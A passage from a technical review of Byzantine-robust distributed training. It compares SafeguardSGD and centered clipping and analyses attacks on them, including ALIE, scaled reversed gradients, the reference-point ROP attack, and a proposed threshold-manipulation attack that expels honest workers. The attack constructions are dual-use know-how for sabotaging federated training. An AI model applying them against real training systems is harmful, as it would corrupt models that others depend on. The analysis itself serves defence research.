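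These formulas don't depend on the attack, but they do depend on the largest distance $V$ between an honest gradient and the true one, a property of the task that the paper sets to 1 for simplicity. Karimireddy and colleagues object that real gradient noise is unlikely to have such a maximum, and that even Gaussian noise doesn't. This objection, too, fits the first version better, because a footnote in the published version extends the results, with extra logarithmic factors, to noise whose tails are as thin as a Gaussian's. The theorem still doesn't cover noise with heavier tails, which Karimireddy and colleagues expect in language tasks and on unbalanced data.

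The proof also gives an explicit threshold for a single window of $T$ rounds. Without the division by the number of trusted workers, it is

$$\theta=8V\sqrt{T\log(16nT/p)},$$

where $p$ bounds the probability that the guarantee fails. This formula is too loose to use as it stands. In the published experiments the windows are about 500 and 3,000 rounds long. With $n=10$ and $p=0.01$, the server would expel a worker at a drift of $2\theta$, which is about $1{,}430V$ for the short window and $3{,}690V$ for the long one. A worker whose gradient is wrong by $V$ in the same direction every round drifts by only $500V$ and $3{,}000V$, so the server would never expel it. Anyone who runs SafeguardSGD on a neural network has to find tighter thresholds in some other way, and the two versions of the paper do this differently.

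### Which version the accusation fits

In their appendix, Karimireddy and colleagues report that SafeguardSGD uses $\theta_0=1$ and $\theta_1=2$ against bit-flipping (their name for sign-flipping), but $\theta_0=2$ and $\theta_1=7$ against label-flipping. They cite sections C.2.1 and C.2.3 of the SafeguardSGD paper for these values.

The numbers come from the paper's first version on the preprint server arXiv, which is labelled version 1.5. It is dated 28 September 2020, the day version 1 appeared on the reviewing site OpenReview, and is described as a polished copy of that text. In version 1.5, section C.2.1 covers sign-flipping and gives 1 and 2, while C.2.3 covers label-flipping and gives 2 and 7. These values and section numbers match the citation. The same sections of the published paper don't contain the numbers, because C.2.1 there covers ALIE and C.2.3 covers an attack in which Byzantine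 workers send gradients that are 1,000 rounds old.

The thresholds for the other attacks also varied. The paper tests two forms of SafeguardSGD. The full form uses two windows, one and six epochs (passes over the training data) long, and the simpler form uses a single window of three epochs.

| Attack in the first version | One window: $\theta$ | Two windows: $\theta_0$, $\theta_1$ |
|---|---|---|
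| Sign-flipping | 2 | 1, 2 |
| Zero gradient | 2 | 1, 2 |
| Delayed gradient | 2 | 2, 7 |
| Label-flipping | 0.4 | 2, 7 |
| ALIE | 0.8 | 0.8, 2 |
| Reversed gradient, scaled by 0.4 | 2 | 1, 2 |
| Reversed gradient, scaled by 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8, 2 |

The last two rows show the same attack at slightly different strengths, yet the single threshold falls from 2 to 0.8. To set it, a real defender would have to know the attacker's scaling factor to one decimal place.

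Allen-Zhu and colleagues set these values automatically. For each attacker, they first ran training for 20 epochs with thresholds around 100, which they considered large enough for this purpose. In every round, the server recorded the smallest value such that at least half the workers lay within that distance of the median worker and at least one lay more than twice as far away. The most frequent value became the threshold for the real run. They stress that this procedure requires knowing only an upper bound on the fraction of faulty workers. But it also requires the attackers to use the same attack in the trial run as in the real one. If they sent honest gradients for 20 epochs and then flipped signs, the server's thresholds would have been set for a different situation. The accusation of attack-specific tuning is therefore fair to the first version, even though the tuning was automatic.

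The published version, which is also the basis of the second arXiv version, replaces the rehearsal with a rule that runs during training. For each worker, the server sorts the distances from that worker's sum to all $n$ sums, including the zero distance to itself, and takes the entry in place $n/2+1$ as the worker's score. The worker with the lowest score becomes the median worker. If its score is $S$, the server expels every worker further away than

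$$1.5\,\max(S,5).$$

The appendix prints "min" in one sentence and "max" in the next. Only "max" makes sense, because honest sums that are 5.8 apart at round 100 will be about 11.6 apart at round 400, and with "min" the limit could never exceed 7.5. The windows are the same as before, but according to a footnote, the first version's 20-epoch rehearsal is gone. The constant 5 is an upper bound on the length of a gradient computed on 500 images before training starts, so it depends on the task and not on the attack.

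The first version's good results apparently didn't depend on its tailored thresholds. On CIFAR-10, the only dataset both versions used, the two-window defence came within 0.3 percentage points of attack-free training, or did better, under sign-flipping, label-flipping, delayed gradients and ALIE. Under the scaled attack, it lost 2.5 points in the first version and 2.4 in the published one.

However, the comparison is flawed because Allen-Zhu and colleagues tuned the learning rate to each attack. Their first version used an initial learning rate of 0.1 in every run and averaged three repetitions. For the published version, they stopped choosing the threshold separately for each attack, but they trained with three different initial learning rates for each combination of attack and defence and reported the best of the three.

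### Results under six attacks

The published experiments train ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, for 140 epochs on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Four of the ten workers are Byzantine. Training with only the honest workers' gradients gives 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 68.0% on CIFAR-100. Random guessing would give 10% and 1%.

Zeno, one of the rivals, is an earlier defence that needs clean data at the server. It scores each gradient by how much a step along it would lower the loss on a few images, minus a small penalty for the gradient's length, and averages the gradients with the best scores. Krum's guarantee doesn't cover four attackers among ten workers, so its column shows results with three attackers.

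| Attack | Safeguard, one window | Safeguard, two windows | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median | Krum (3 attackers) | Zeno |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIE | 92.0 / 68.3 | 91.8 / 68.0 | 21.4 / 6.6 | 22.0 / 5.8 | 22.4 / 6.1 | 33.4 / 10.9 |
| Sign-flipping | 91.9 / 68.0 | 92.1 / 68.1 | 22.0 / 2.1 | 59.7 / 10.2 | 70.9 / 28.3 | 22.4 / 2.6 |
| Label-flipping | 92.3 / 69.4 | 92.4 / 68.8 | 31.9 / 5.3 | 83.1 / 51.9 | 83.5 / 51.7 | 91.7 / 67.9 |
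| Delayed gradient | 91.6 / 67.0 | 91.4 / 66.4 | 29.4 / 4.0 | 74.4 / 36.3 | 79.3 / 44.9 | 77.3 / 36.6 |
| Reversed, scaled by 0.6 | 89.0 / 59.9 | 89.3 / 60.0 | 21.4 / 2.0 | 23.1 / 1.9 | 28.7 / 1.7 | 74.5 / 5.0 |
| Reversed, scaled by 0.7 | 91.2 / 59.8 | 92.1 / 64.9 | 21.6 / 2.1 | 20.0 / 2.0 | 24.5 / 1.6 | 33.4 / 3.3 |
| Lowest of the six | 89.0 / 59.8 | 89.3 / 60.0 | 21.4 / 2.0 | 20.0 / 1.9 | 22.4 / 1.6 | 22.4 / 2.6 |

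*Accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100. Each figure is the best of three learning rates.*

The bottom row overstates every defence's worst-case accuracy, because the learning rate changes from row to row. It is $\max_a\min_s$ instead of $\min_s\max_a$, where $s$ is the learning rate. The other defences had the same advantage, so it can't explain SafeguardSGD's worst-case lead of more than 50 points.

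Some of that lead comes from weak baselines. The geometric median in these tests had to be one of the ten gradients received, so it kept the full noise of a single batch. None of the competing defences used worker momentum. Under sign-flipping, a plain average of all ten gradients, with no defence, beat every older defence, reaching 81.4% on CIFAR-10 and 38.3% on CIFAR-100. With six honest gradients and four reversed ones, the average still points in the right direction, at a fifth of the true gradient's size.

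Zeno's results are hard to interpret. The paper attributes Zeno's 22.4% under sign-flipping to the server checking each gradient on only ten images. But in the paper's first version, Zeno used four images and reached 74.4%, so the number of images can't be the whole explanation. The difference suggests that Zeno is sensitive to other details of the training setup, several of which changed between the versions.

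SafeguardSGD expelled no attackers under label-flipping or delayed gradients. It averaged all ten gradients and lost at most 1.6 points, because these gradients do little harm. Under ALIE and sign-flipping, it expelled all four attackers within 150 rounds. Allen-Zhu and colleagues also tried an attacker that behaves honestly for half an epoch before starting ALIE. Changing tactics partway through training doesn't help this kind of attack. The attacker's distance from the median grew at the honest rate at first and then in a straight line, so the server caught it quickly.

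### An attack just below the threshold

SafeguardSGD's inventors designed the scaled attack by looking for the strongest reversed gradient that the server would accept without expelling the worker. Each Byzantine worker sends $-c\,g$, where $g$ is its gradient. This is a form of IPM with a strength chosen for SafeguardSGD. With $c=0.6$, the server expelled no workers, and accuracy fell from 91.7% to 89.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.0% to 60.0% on CIFAR-100.

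At $c=0.7$ the server caught some attackers, depending on chance and the learning rate. In three runs on CIFAR-10, the two-window version expelled one, two and four attackers, and accuracy returned to normal. On CIFAR-100 it expelled two in each run. The one-window version expelled one attacker in one of its three CIFAR-100 runs and none in the other two, and its accuracy stayed at 59.8%.

The damage is limited because the average still points the right way. If nobody is expelled, its expected value is

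$$\frac{6-4c}{10}\,\nabla,$$

with $\nabla$ for the true gradient. For $c=0.6$, this is 36% of the proper length. Plain sign-flipping would shorten the step to 20%, but only until the server expels the attackers, whereas the weaker attack can continue for the whole of training. A defender who knew about the attack could restore the average step length by raising the learning rate 2.8-fold. The experimenters could do part of this when they picked the best learning rate for each attack, so a defender with one fixed learning rate might lose more than eight points on CIFAR-100.

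Testing two values of $c$ is also a coarse search. The right value depends on the setup (in the first version, 0.4 went mostly unnoticed and 0.5 led to some expulsions), and a determined attacker would try values between 0.6 and 0.7 or vary $c$ during training.

### Turning the automatic threshold against honest workers

The published rule computes $S$ from the workers' sums, including the attackers' sums. None of the six attacks exploits this, but a short calculation suggests that another attack could.

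Suppose that in every round all four attackers send the average of the same two honest workers' gradients. Their sums then lie exactly halfway between those two workers' sums. In the measurements at round 100, the distance between two honest sums is roughly the same for every pair. Call this distance $D$. The four attackers' sums and the two honest workers' sums all lie within $D/2$ of any attacker's sum, which makes six sums including its own. Each attacker's score is therefore $D/2$, while every honest worker's score is at least $D$. An attacker becomes the median worker, with $S=D/2$.

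The other four honest sums lie $\sqrt3D/2$, or about $0.87D$, from the attackers. The server expels every worker beyond $1.5\max(D/2,5)$, and $0.87D$ exceeds this limit once $D$ passes about 8.7. If $D$ is 5.8 at round 100 and grows as the square root of time, that happens near round 220, less than halfway through the short window. The server would then expel four of the six honest workers and keep all four attackers, so attackers would outnumber honest workers two to one.

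For this attack, the attackers need to see two honest workers' gradients in each round, which the standard threat model allows. The attack would fail against the theoretical thresholds, because they never fall below $D$. Allen-Zhu and colleagues state in a footnote that a proof similar to the original also covers the automatic rule. But the original proof protects honest workers only if the threshold is at least $D$, and here the attackers have halved the threshold. Raising the factor from 1.5 to 2 would stop this particular attack, so the factor matters, although the paper says it requires no tuning.

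### Spending the whole allowance at once

The length of the windows also affects security, as an attack on an older algorithm shows. *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018) proposed the same kind of filter for convex problems, where the loss is shaped like a bowl, unlike the loss of a neural network. In that algorithm, the server adds up each worker's gradients over the entire run without restarting. The threshold must therefore be at least as large as an honest worker's drift over the whole run, which an attacker can measure by training a model normally.

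Allen-Zhu and colleagues designed attackers who use up this allowance in five consecutive epochs and are honest the rest of the time. During those epochs, four of the ten workers send their gradients multiplied by −5. The average becomes $(6-20)/10=-1.4$ times the true gradient, so the loss rises rapidly. The server can't identify the attackers because their total drift is no larger than an honest worker's.

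The outcome depended on when the burst began in a 200-epoch run. A burst that began by epoch 75 made the model's parameters overflow within one epoch. One that began between epochs 80 and 115, after the first learning-rate cut, reduced accuracy to chance within one epoch and made training diverge completely within three. One that began between epochs 120 and 155 reduced accuracy to 11% in two epochs, and accuracy never recovered above 40%.

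Restarting the sums makes such bursts much smaller. Honest drift grows like the square root of time, so a one-epoch window needs an allowance about 14 times smaller than a 200-epoch window. But the attacker gets a new allowance after every restart, so six bursts in the same direction could add up to six one-epoch allowances. The six-epoch window limits that total to $\sqrt6$, or about 2.4, one-epoch allowances.

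In one variant, expulsion is temporary because the server trusts every worker again at regular intervals. This lets workers with a passing fault return and even allows workers to swap identities between resets, but it also readmits the attackers. In the first version, with a reset every two epochs, accuracy under ALIE zigzagged as the server readmitted the attackers and expelled them again. It peaked at 87%, compared with 29% for the best rival. Karimireddy and colleagues call permanent expulsion a high-risk decision and consider the resets sensitive to the choice of settings.

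### One enormous vector

SafeguardSGD averages each round's gradients before that round's expulsions take effect, so every attacker gets at least one gradient into the model. Karimireddy and colleagues tested what happens when that gradient is enormous. They trained on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, four of them Byzantine, and set SafeguardSGD's thresholds to 20 and 50, many times larger than the thresholds they had criticised. The attackers sent random vectors whose entries had a standard deviation of $10^8$, starting in either the first round or round 2,000.

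If the four attackers draw their vectors independently, the average of all ten vectors has entries of about $2\times10^7$. At the learning rate of 0.1, one step changes a typical parameter by about two million. The server expels the attackers from the next round on, but by then the model can no longer recover. Centered clipping withstood the same attack, even without worker momentum.

The theory excludes such vectors by assuming that no worker's gradient is further than $V$ from the true one. Allen-Zhu and colleagues justify this in a footnote by saying that an extra safeguard could easily catch any gradient more than $2V$ from the majority. That would stop the enormous vectors, but the safeguard isn't part of the algorithm as printed, and it adds a third threshold, which the defender must derive from the largest error an honest gradient can have. The server could also leave newly expelled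 workers out of the current average, which needs no further threshold, but Karimireddy and colleagues note that the proof depends on the one-round delay.

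## Centered clipping and the attack on its reference point

Karimireddy and colleagues objected to SafeguardSGD's thresholds and offered centered clipping as a rule that needs no tuning for each attack. It excludes no workers and only limits each one's contribution to within a radius $\tau$ (100 by default) of a reference point, normally the previous round's aggregate. The same radius is used for every attack, but the rule must also withstand attackers who know how it works. In 2022, Özfatura and colleagues designed an attack that exploits the reference point, and it did far more damage than the attacks in the original tests.

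### One clipping step

Let $v$ be the previous aggregate and $m_i$ the vector from worker $i$. The server computes

$$v_{\text{new}}=v+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i-v)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert m_i-v\rVert}\right).$$

It can repeat the step with $v_{\text{new}}$ in place of $v$, but by default it does this once per round.

Suppose $v=(2,1)$ and $\tau=2$. Four honest workers send (3, 1), (2, 2), (3, 2) and (4, 1), and an attacker sends (−28, −39). The honest vectors differ from $v$ by (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 0), all within the radius. The attacker's vector differs by (−30, −40), which has length 50, so the server shortens it to (−1.2, −1.6). The average of the five differences is (0.56, 0.08), and adding it to $v$ gives the new aggregate, (2.56, 1.08). The honest mean is (3, 1.5), and a plain average of all five vectors would be (−3.2, −6.6).

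If the attacker had sent $v$ itself, the result would have been (2.8, 1.4). The attack moved the result by 0.4, which is $\tau/n$, and a longer vector in the same direction would not have moved it further. In general, $f$ attackers can shift one step by at most $\delta\tau$.

Centered clipping uses every worker's update, which helps it learn rare classes that median-like rules can miss. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on MNIST with 16 honest workers and one image per batch. Half the images belonged to one class and a quarter to another. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum learned only these two classes, which limited their accuracy to 75%, while centered clipping also learned the rarer ones.

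### Why the server must know who sent what

Centered clipping remembers the last aggregate, but not which worker sent which vector. If two workers swapped vectors, the output would not change. Karimireddy and colleagues call such rules permutation-invariant, and the four older rules share this property. Their theorem on rules without memory covers all of them: on some training problem, the final loss exceeds the minimum by at least an amount of order

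$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the honest gradients and $\mu$ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum. The error is therefore larger for flatter losses.

A small example of the proof's two indistinguishable problems has one parameter $x$, with $\mu=\sigma=1$ and $\delta=0.24$. In the first problem, everyone is honest, and each worker's gradient is $x-5$ with probability 4% and $x$ otherwise. The average gradient is $x-0.2$, so the best parameter value is 0.2. In the second problem, the honest gradient is always $x$ and the best value is 0, but in each round as many attackers send $x-5$ as workers would have drawn it in the first problem. With probability at least one half, the server receives the same collection of gradients in every round of both problems. Its safest choice is 0.1, which leaves the loss 0.005 too high in either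 case.

The theorem requires $\delta n\ge4(1+\log t)$ attackers for $t$ rounds. A run of 1,000 rounds needs at least 32, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover a long run with 25 workers. The weakness still appeared in that setting, where centered clipping without momentum lost much of its accuracy under ALIE, as the other rules did.

Worker momentum escapes the theorem because the workers' running averages differ between the two problems. In the first, they all approach $x-0.2$. In the second, the honest averages stay at $x$ whatever the attackers send, so the server can tell the problems apart. After many rounds, the squared error of a robust aggregation rule is at most

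$$2c\,\delta\sigma^2(1-\beta),$$

with $c$ the constant from the definition of a robust aggregator. At $\beta=0.9$ a tenth of the original bound remains. To remove the error entirely, the defender must bring $\beta$ closer to 1 in longer runs, with $1-\beta$ falling as one over the square root of the number of rounds. So $\beta$ depends on the length of training, the noise and the shape of the loss, but not on the attack.

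### One radius for four attacks

The main experiments trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with 25 workers, batches of 32 images, and $\beta$ at 0, 0.9 or 0.99. The attacks were sign-flipping, label-flipping, ALIE and IPM. Centered clipping performed best in almost every case, and against ALIE and IPM it performed nearly as well as training without attackers.

The number of attackers it faced is unclear. According to the main text there were 5, or 11 for IPM, but according to the appendix there were 11 in every run with a robust rule. The appendix also gives ALIE's strength as $z\approx1.06$, which fits 11 attackers and not 5, and the attack-free baseline has 14 workers, which is 25 minus 11. These details favour 11, at least for ALIE, but they don't settle the number for the two flipping attacks. The number matters there because sign-flipping by 5 of 25 workers shortens the average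 gradient to 60% of its length, while 11 shorten it to 12%.

Karimireddy and colleagues based their claim that the radius hardly matters on runs without momentum at $\tau=0.1$, 10 and 1,000, each with 1, 3 and 5 clipping steps per round. Accuracy was stable across all nine combinations, so they concluded that centered clipping is insensitive to its settings and made one step the default.

The test is weak evidence about the choice of radius, because a radius of 1,000 probably clipped nothing. Allen-Zhu and colleagues put the length of an early gradient of the same kind of network at no more than 5, on batches of 500 images. Gradients on batches of 32 are noisier, but none of the four attacks sends unusually long vectors. Without clipping, the rule is a plain average, and if that did as well as a radius of 0.1, the results under these attacks don't show whether the radius matters.

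Long vectors would have done so. Suppose a fraction $\delta$ of the workers always send very distant vectors in the same direction, while the honest vectors stay within the radius. Each step pushes the aggregate away by $\delta\tau$, and the honest workers pull it back by $1-\delta$ times its distance $D$ from their mean. The two balance when

$$D=\frac{\delta\tau}{1-\delta}.$$

With 5 attackers among 25 workers, $D$ is 2.5 for $\tau=10$ and 250 for $\tau=1{,}000$. If the attackers push against a gradient of length 5, a radius of 10 halves the step and a radius of 1,000 reverses it. In their comparison with SafeguardSGD, Karimireddy and colleagues tested very large vectors at $\tau=100$, but those vectors were random, so their effects largely cancelled from round to round.

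### The right radius depends on the noise

A small radius limits the attackers but also shortens honest vectors. An honest vector at distance $d>\tau$ from the reference point loses $d-\tau$, which is at most $d^2/\tau$. Karimireddy and colleagues build their proof on this inequality, as does the later analysis in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025). Leaving out constants and a term that doesn't involve $\tau$, the squared error is at most

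$$\frac{(\rho^2+B^2)^2}{\tau^2}+\delta^2\tau^2,$$

where $\rho^2$ is the expected squared distance between honest vectors and $B^2$ bounds the squared error of the reference point. The first term comes from clipping honest workers and the second from the attackers. The original proof balances them with

$$\tau^2=\frac{4(1-\delta)\left(4\rho^2+\tfrac43B^2\right)}{\sqrt3\,\delta}.$$

For $\delta=0.1$ and $B=\rho$, this makes $\tau$ about 10.5 times $\rho$. The formula doesn't depend on the attack, but $\rho$ depends on the model, the batch size and the momentum, so a radius of 100 can't be right for every task. The sum of the two terms is about 50 times its minimum if $\tau$ is wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction, and 5,000 times if it is wrong by a factor of 100. At least one end of the range from 0.1 to 1,000 must be wrong by a factor of 100 or more, and so have a very poor guarantee.

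Clipping radii $\tau$ from different papers are harder to compare because momentum is computed in two ways. The averaged version multiplies the new gradient by $1-\beta$, but many programs omit this factor and compute $g+\beta m$, which makes the vectors $1/(1-\beta)$ times as long. Karimireddy and colleagues keep $\tau$ constant in the version without the factor and multiply it by $1-\beta$ in the averaged version, so a radius of 100 becomes 10 at $\beta=0.9$ and 1 at $\beta=0.99$. Their own formula would shrink the radius by only $\sqrt{10}$ between $\beta=0.9$ and $\beta=0.99$, because it makes $\tau$ scale with the standard deviation of the honest vectors.

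*A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* shows by counterexample that centered clipping does not satisfy the $(f,\kappa)$ definition of robustness for any fixed radius. In the counterexample, 20 honest workers send 0 and 5 attackers send 50, with a radius of $\tau=100$ and a reference point of 0. The server clips nothing and returns 10, however many steps it takes. A robust rule would have to return exactly 0, because the honest vectors are identical.

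A poorly chosen threshold can also do harm without any attacker. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) tested a related method, Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, which clips the changes in the workers' momentum. With 20 honest workers, it had the worst accuracy of the methods compared. Avoiding the bias from clipping requires choosing the threshold carefully, which in this case meant an extra search over the values 100, 10 and 1.

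The reference point matters as much as the radius. The guarantee holds after one clipping step only if $B^2\le\rho^2$, meaning that the reference point is about as close to the honest mean as a typical honest vector is. If the reference point starts farther away, the theorem requires many steps and applies only with at most 10% attackers. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (2026) also requires a reference point near the honest mean and a matching radius. In practice, the reference point is the last aggregate, which the attackers helped to produce.

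### An attack that starts from the reference point

Özfatura and colleagues noticed that ALIE and IPM are built around the current honest mean, while centered clipping measures distance from the previous aggregate. This mismatch protects the server. In the two-dimensional example, the honest mean (3, 1.5) differs from $v$ by (1, 0.5). If an attacker starts at the honest mean and adds a harmful shift of length 2 at right angles to $v$, the result is 2.29 from $v$. Clipping reduces the harmful part to 1.75, and the rest of the clipped vector is 87% of the honest step, which helps training.

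Their attack, relocated orthogonal perturbation (ROP), removes the mismatch by starting from $v$. In each round the attackers do the following:

1. They choose a target direction, by default 90% of the previous aggregate plus 10% of the current honest mean.
2. They take a vector whose entries are all 1 and subtract its projection onto the target, which leaves a vector at right angles to the target.
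3. They scale this vector to length $z$, add it to the previous aggregate, and all send the result.

With $v=(2,1)$ as both target and starting point, the projection of (1, 1) onto $v$ is (1.2, 0.6), and subtracting it leaves (−0.2, 0.4). Scaled to length 2, this becomes (−0.89, 1.79), which the attacker adds to $v$ to send (1.11, 2.79). That vector lies exactly at the clipping radius, so the server accepts it unclipped. The new aggregate is (2.62, 1.76), compared with (2.8, 1.4) if the attacker had sent $v$.

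The shift is again 0.4, the most that one attacker among five can achieve. The attack is strong because its errors add up over repeated rounds. Momentum makes the aggregate change slowly, so a vector at right angles to it also keeps roughly the same direction. Özfatura and colleagues found the same consistency in ALIE, whose consecutive shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.94 without momentum and 0.999 at $\beta=0.99$ (1 means the same direction). When they reversed ALIE's sign every other round, training under a trimmed mean converged normally.

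A smaller radius doesn't solve the problem. If honest vectors lie within the radius, the balance calculated above applies, and the bias is a quarter of $\tau$ with 20% attackers. If $\tau$ is much smaller than the typical noise $N$ in an honest vector, the server clips nearly everyone to the same length. The honest vectors then mostly cancel because their noise points in different directions, while the attackers' vectors add up. Assuming the noise is at right angles to the attack, which is nearly true with many parameters, the balance lies at

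$$D=\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1-2\delta}}\,N,$$

or about $0.26N$ for 20% attackers. The radius has dropped out. Momentum still helps, but only with the part of $N$ that comes from sampling noise.

Filtering by angle, to favour vectors that point in a similar direction to the previous aggregate, would probably make things worse because it would favour the attackers. With $\tau=1$ and $\beta=0.9$, the attackers' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.44 with the previous aggregate, compared with 0.07 for the honest mean.

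### What the attacker must know

The standard version of ROP uses the honest workers' current mean, which only a very well-informed attacker has. The previous aggregate is much easier to get. Every worker receives the model before and after each update, and $x_{t+1}=x_t-\gamma v$, so

$$v=\frac{x_t-x_{t+1}}{\gamma}.$$

The attacker needs to know only the learning rate $\gamma$, which federated servers normally send out. It does not need to know $\tau$ or even which aggregation rule the server uses. Lengths $z$ of 1, 10 and 100 worked equally well against centered clipping, since the server shortens any vector that is too long.

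Özfatura and colleagues also tried a version of the attack that uses only the previous aggregate. On CIFAR-10 with $\tau=1$ and $\beta=0.9$, it reduced accuracy to 40%, compared with 46% for the standard version. At $\beta=0.99$ it was somewhat weaker, reducing accuracy to 57%, compared with 49% for the standard version. An ordinary participant could therefore carry out most of this attack without observing the other participants. The starting point mattered, because accuracy at $\beta=0.9$ fell only to 64% when the attackers added the same kind of shift to the honest mean instead of the previous aggregate.

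### Losses by dataset, radius and momentum

The main tests used 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, and one clipping step per round. The abstract reports accuracy losses of up to 33 percentage points, but the difference in accuracy between attacks is sometimes larger. Each cell below gives the accuracy under ROP, then the lowest accuracy under any of the four older attacks.

| Dataset | $\tau=1$, $\beta=0$ | $\tau=1$, $\beta=0.9$ | $\tau=1$, $\beta=0.99$ | $\tau=0.1$, $\beta=0.99$ |
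|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 70.6 / 84.8 | 79.3 / 89.2 | 83.8 / 88.5 | 85.2 / 88.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 22.8 / 36.9 | 46.2 / 80.1 | 48.9 / 81.9 | 64.8 / 74.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6.4 / 16.3 | 10.7 / 45.9 | 19.2 / 53.4 | 33.4 / 44.8 |
| MNIST, unequal data | 78.8 / 96.2 | 95.4 / 97.9 | 97.7 / 97.8 | 9.9 / 10.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, unequal data | 68.0 / 46.4 | 75.5 / 87.0 | 75.2 / 87.3 | 42.0 / 10.0 |
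| CIFAR-10, unequal data | 19.6 / 38.9 | 23.6 / 60.5 | 26.4 / 60.8 | 18.2 / 33.7 |

*Accuracy in percent under centered clipping. "Unequal data" means that workers held different mixes of classes.*

The setting $\tau=1$, $\beta=0.99$ is the closest to the original recommendation, because a radius of 100 converts to 1 at that momentum. Its worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 49% with ROP and would have been 82% without it. The original default at $\beta=0.9$ would convert to a radius of 10, which Özfatura and colleagues left out because they observed that training was more likely to diverge at radii of 10 and above.

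The last column shows why the radius must suit the task. When all workers had similar data, reducing $\tau$ from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy under ROP from 49% to 65% on CIFAR-10. When their data differed, the model failed to learn properly with the smaller radius and strong momentum, even without attackers. Özfatura and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that all radii work equally well. The original grid used no momentum and similar data on every worker, so its results may have been accurate for that case but didn't justify a general rule.

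Without momentum, even a single ROP attacker among 25 workers reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 60%, while ALIE left it at 87%. With momentum ($\beta=0.9$), accuracy was 85% with one attacker, 80% with two and 72% with three. One or two attackers among 25 workers are within the 10% that the theorem on centered clipping covers.

At $\beta=0.99$ on CIFAR-10 with similar data, ROP also reduced accuracy to 53% with the geometric median and 66% with the trimmed mean. Across all five attacks, the trimmed mean therefore had a higher worst-case accuracy than centered clipping with either radius, the reverse of what results from the original four attacks suggested.

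### Clipping in sequence

Özfatura and colleagues propose a fix, sequential centered clipping, which makes the reference point harder to predict. The server sorts the workers by how closely their vectors align with the previous aggregate and divides the sorted list into clusters. It then forms small groups, drawing one worker at random from each cluster. It averages the first group, clips that average around the previous aggregate, and uses the result as the reference point for the second group, and so on. With 25 workers in groups of three, the reference point moves nine times in a round.

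Identical attack vectors tend to fall into the same cluster, so most groups contain at most one attacker, and averaging dilutes that attacker's vector. The attackers also can't predict which reference point will apply to them. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, sequential clipping raised accuracy under all the attacks, and with $\beta=0.9$ it came close to attack-free accuracy. A variant with a second clipping stage fully restored accuracy under ROP, but did no better than ordinary centered clipping under the other attacks.

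These experiments reused ROP in the form that had worked against the original rule. An attacker who knows about the sorting could send different vectors that fall into different clusters, so that some groups contain two or three attackers. Özfatura and colleagues acknowledge that ALIE can already have this effect when honest vectors vary a lot, which is why they recommend momentum. The order of the groups is another risk, because the algorithm as printed replaces the reference point with a group's average whenever that average lies within the radius. If the radius is large, the final aggregate may therefore be the average of the last three workers, and a single attacker among them has a weight of one third instead of 1/25.

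### Dropping distant vectors instead of shortening them

Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) address the bias in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*. They show that repeated centered clipping is equivalent to minimizing the Huber loss, which grows with the square of the distance up to $\tau$ and linearly beyond it. An attacker therefore continues to influence the estimate no matter how far away it is. In one of their examples, 10 honest points are scattered around (0, 0) and 9 attackers are near (10, 10). The clipping estimate moves away from (0, 0) even when it starts there.

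Their truncated-quadratic rule uses a loss that stays flat beyond $\tau$. In each step, the server ignores vectors outside the radius instead of shortening them:

$$v_{\text{new}}=v+\frac1n\sum_{i:\,\lVert x_i-v\rVert\le\tau}(x_i-v).$$

The radius follows from

$$\tau^2=\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\left(\lVert v-\bar x\rVert^2+V\right),$$

where $\bar x$ is the honest mean and $V$ the variance of the honest vectors. The server knows neither. It estimates $\bar x$ by the coordinate-wise median and $V$ from the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the values from their own median. The radius thus adapts to the task, and the defender has to supply only $\delta$. In tests on MNIST, the estimated radius worked about as well as the true one.

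Wang and colleagues then ran six attacks against each rule: ALIE, IPM, sign-flipping, label-flipping, the mimic attack and random noise. The Huber rule represented centered clipping. Some results in their table are lower than the worst case listed in the same row, so the table below uses the lowest result across the attacks.

| Rule | MNIST, 5 of 20 attackers | MNIST, 7 of 20 attackers | CIFAR-10, 4 of 25 attackers |
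|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated-quadratic | 95.0 | 91.5 | 68.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 88.1 | 57.8 | 51.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 87.9 | 31.7 | 46.8 |
| Geometric median | 21.6 | 9.5 | 53.3 |
| Krum | 12.6 | 65.0 | 39.9 |
| Huber | 9.8 | 9.8 | 42.2 |

*Lowest accuracy in percent over six attacks, with different data on each worker.*

The lead is large, but the attacks suit the new rule. Wang and colleagues deliberately made IPM's vectors long, at nine times the length of the honest mean with 5 attackers among 20 workers. A rule that drops distant vectors works best against such vectors. Under attacks whose vectors resemble the honest ones, dropping has a drawback, because it can also remove honest workers with unusual data. With 7 attackers on MNIST, the truncated-quadratic rule reached 91.5% under ALIE and 94.1% under the mimic attack, while the Huber rule reached 94.3% and 96.0%.

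They didn't test ROP, which sends vectors close to the reference point. An attacker who stays just inside the radius loses nothing to truncation, and the balance between attackers and honest workers is the same as under clipping, $D=\delta\tau/(1-\delta)$. With the radius that Wang and colleagues prescribe, this gives

$$D^2=\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,V.$$

Their theorem gives the same bias for the Huber rule when all attackers pull in one direction. The factor $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ also equals $f/(n-2f)$, the lower bound that Allouah and colleagues proved for every aggregation rule. The truncated-quadratic rule can therefore remove the bias caused by distant vectors, but no rule that uses only the current vectors, including this one, can guarantee a smaller error against attackers who stay close.

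## A fixed clipping threshold and one computed from the updates

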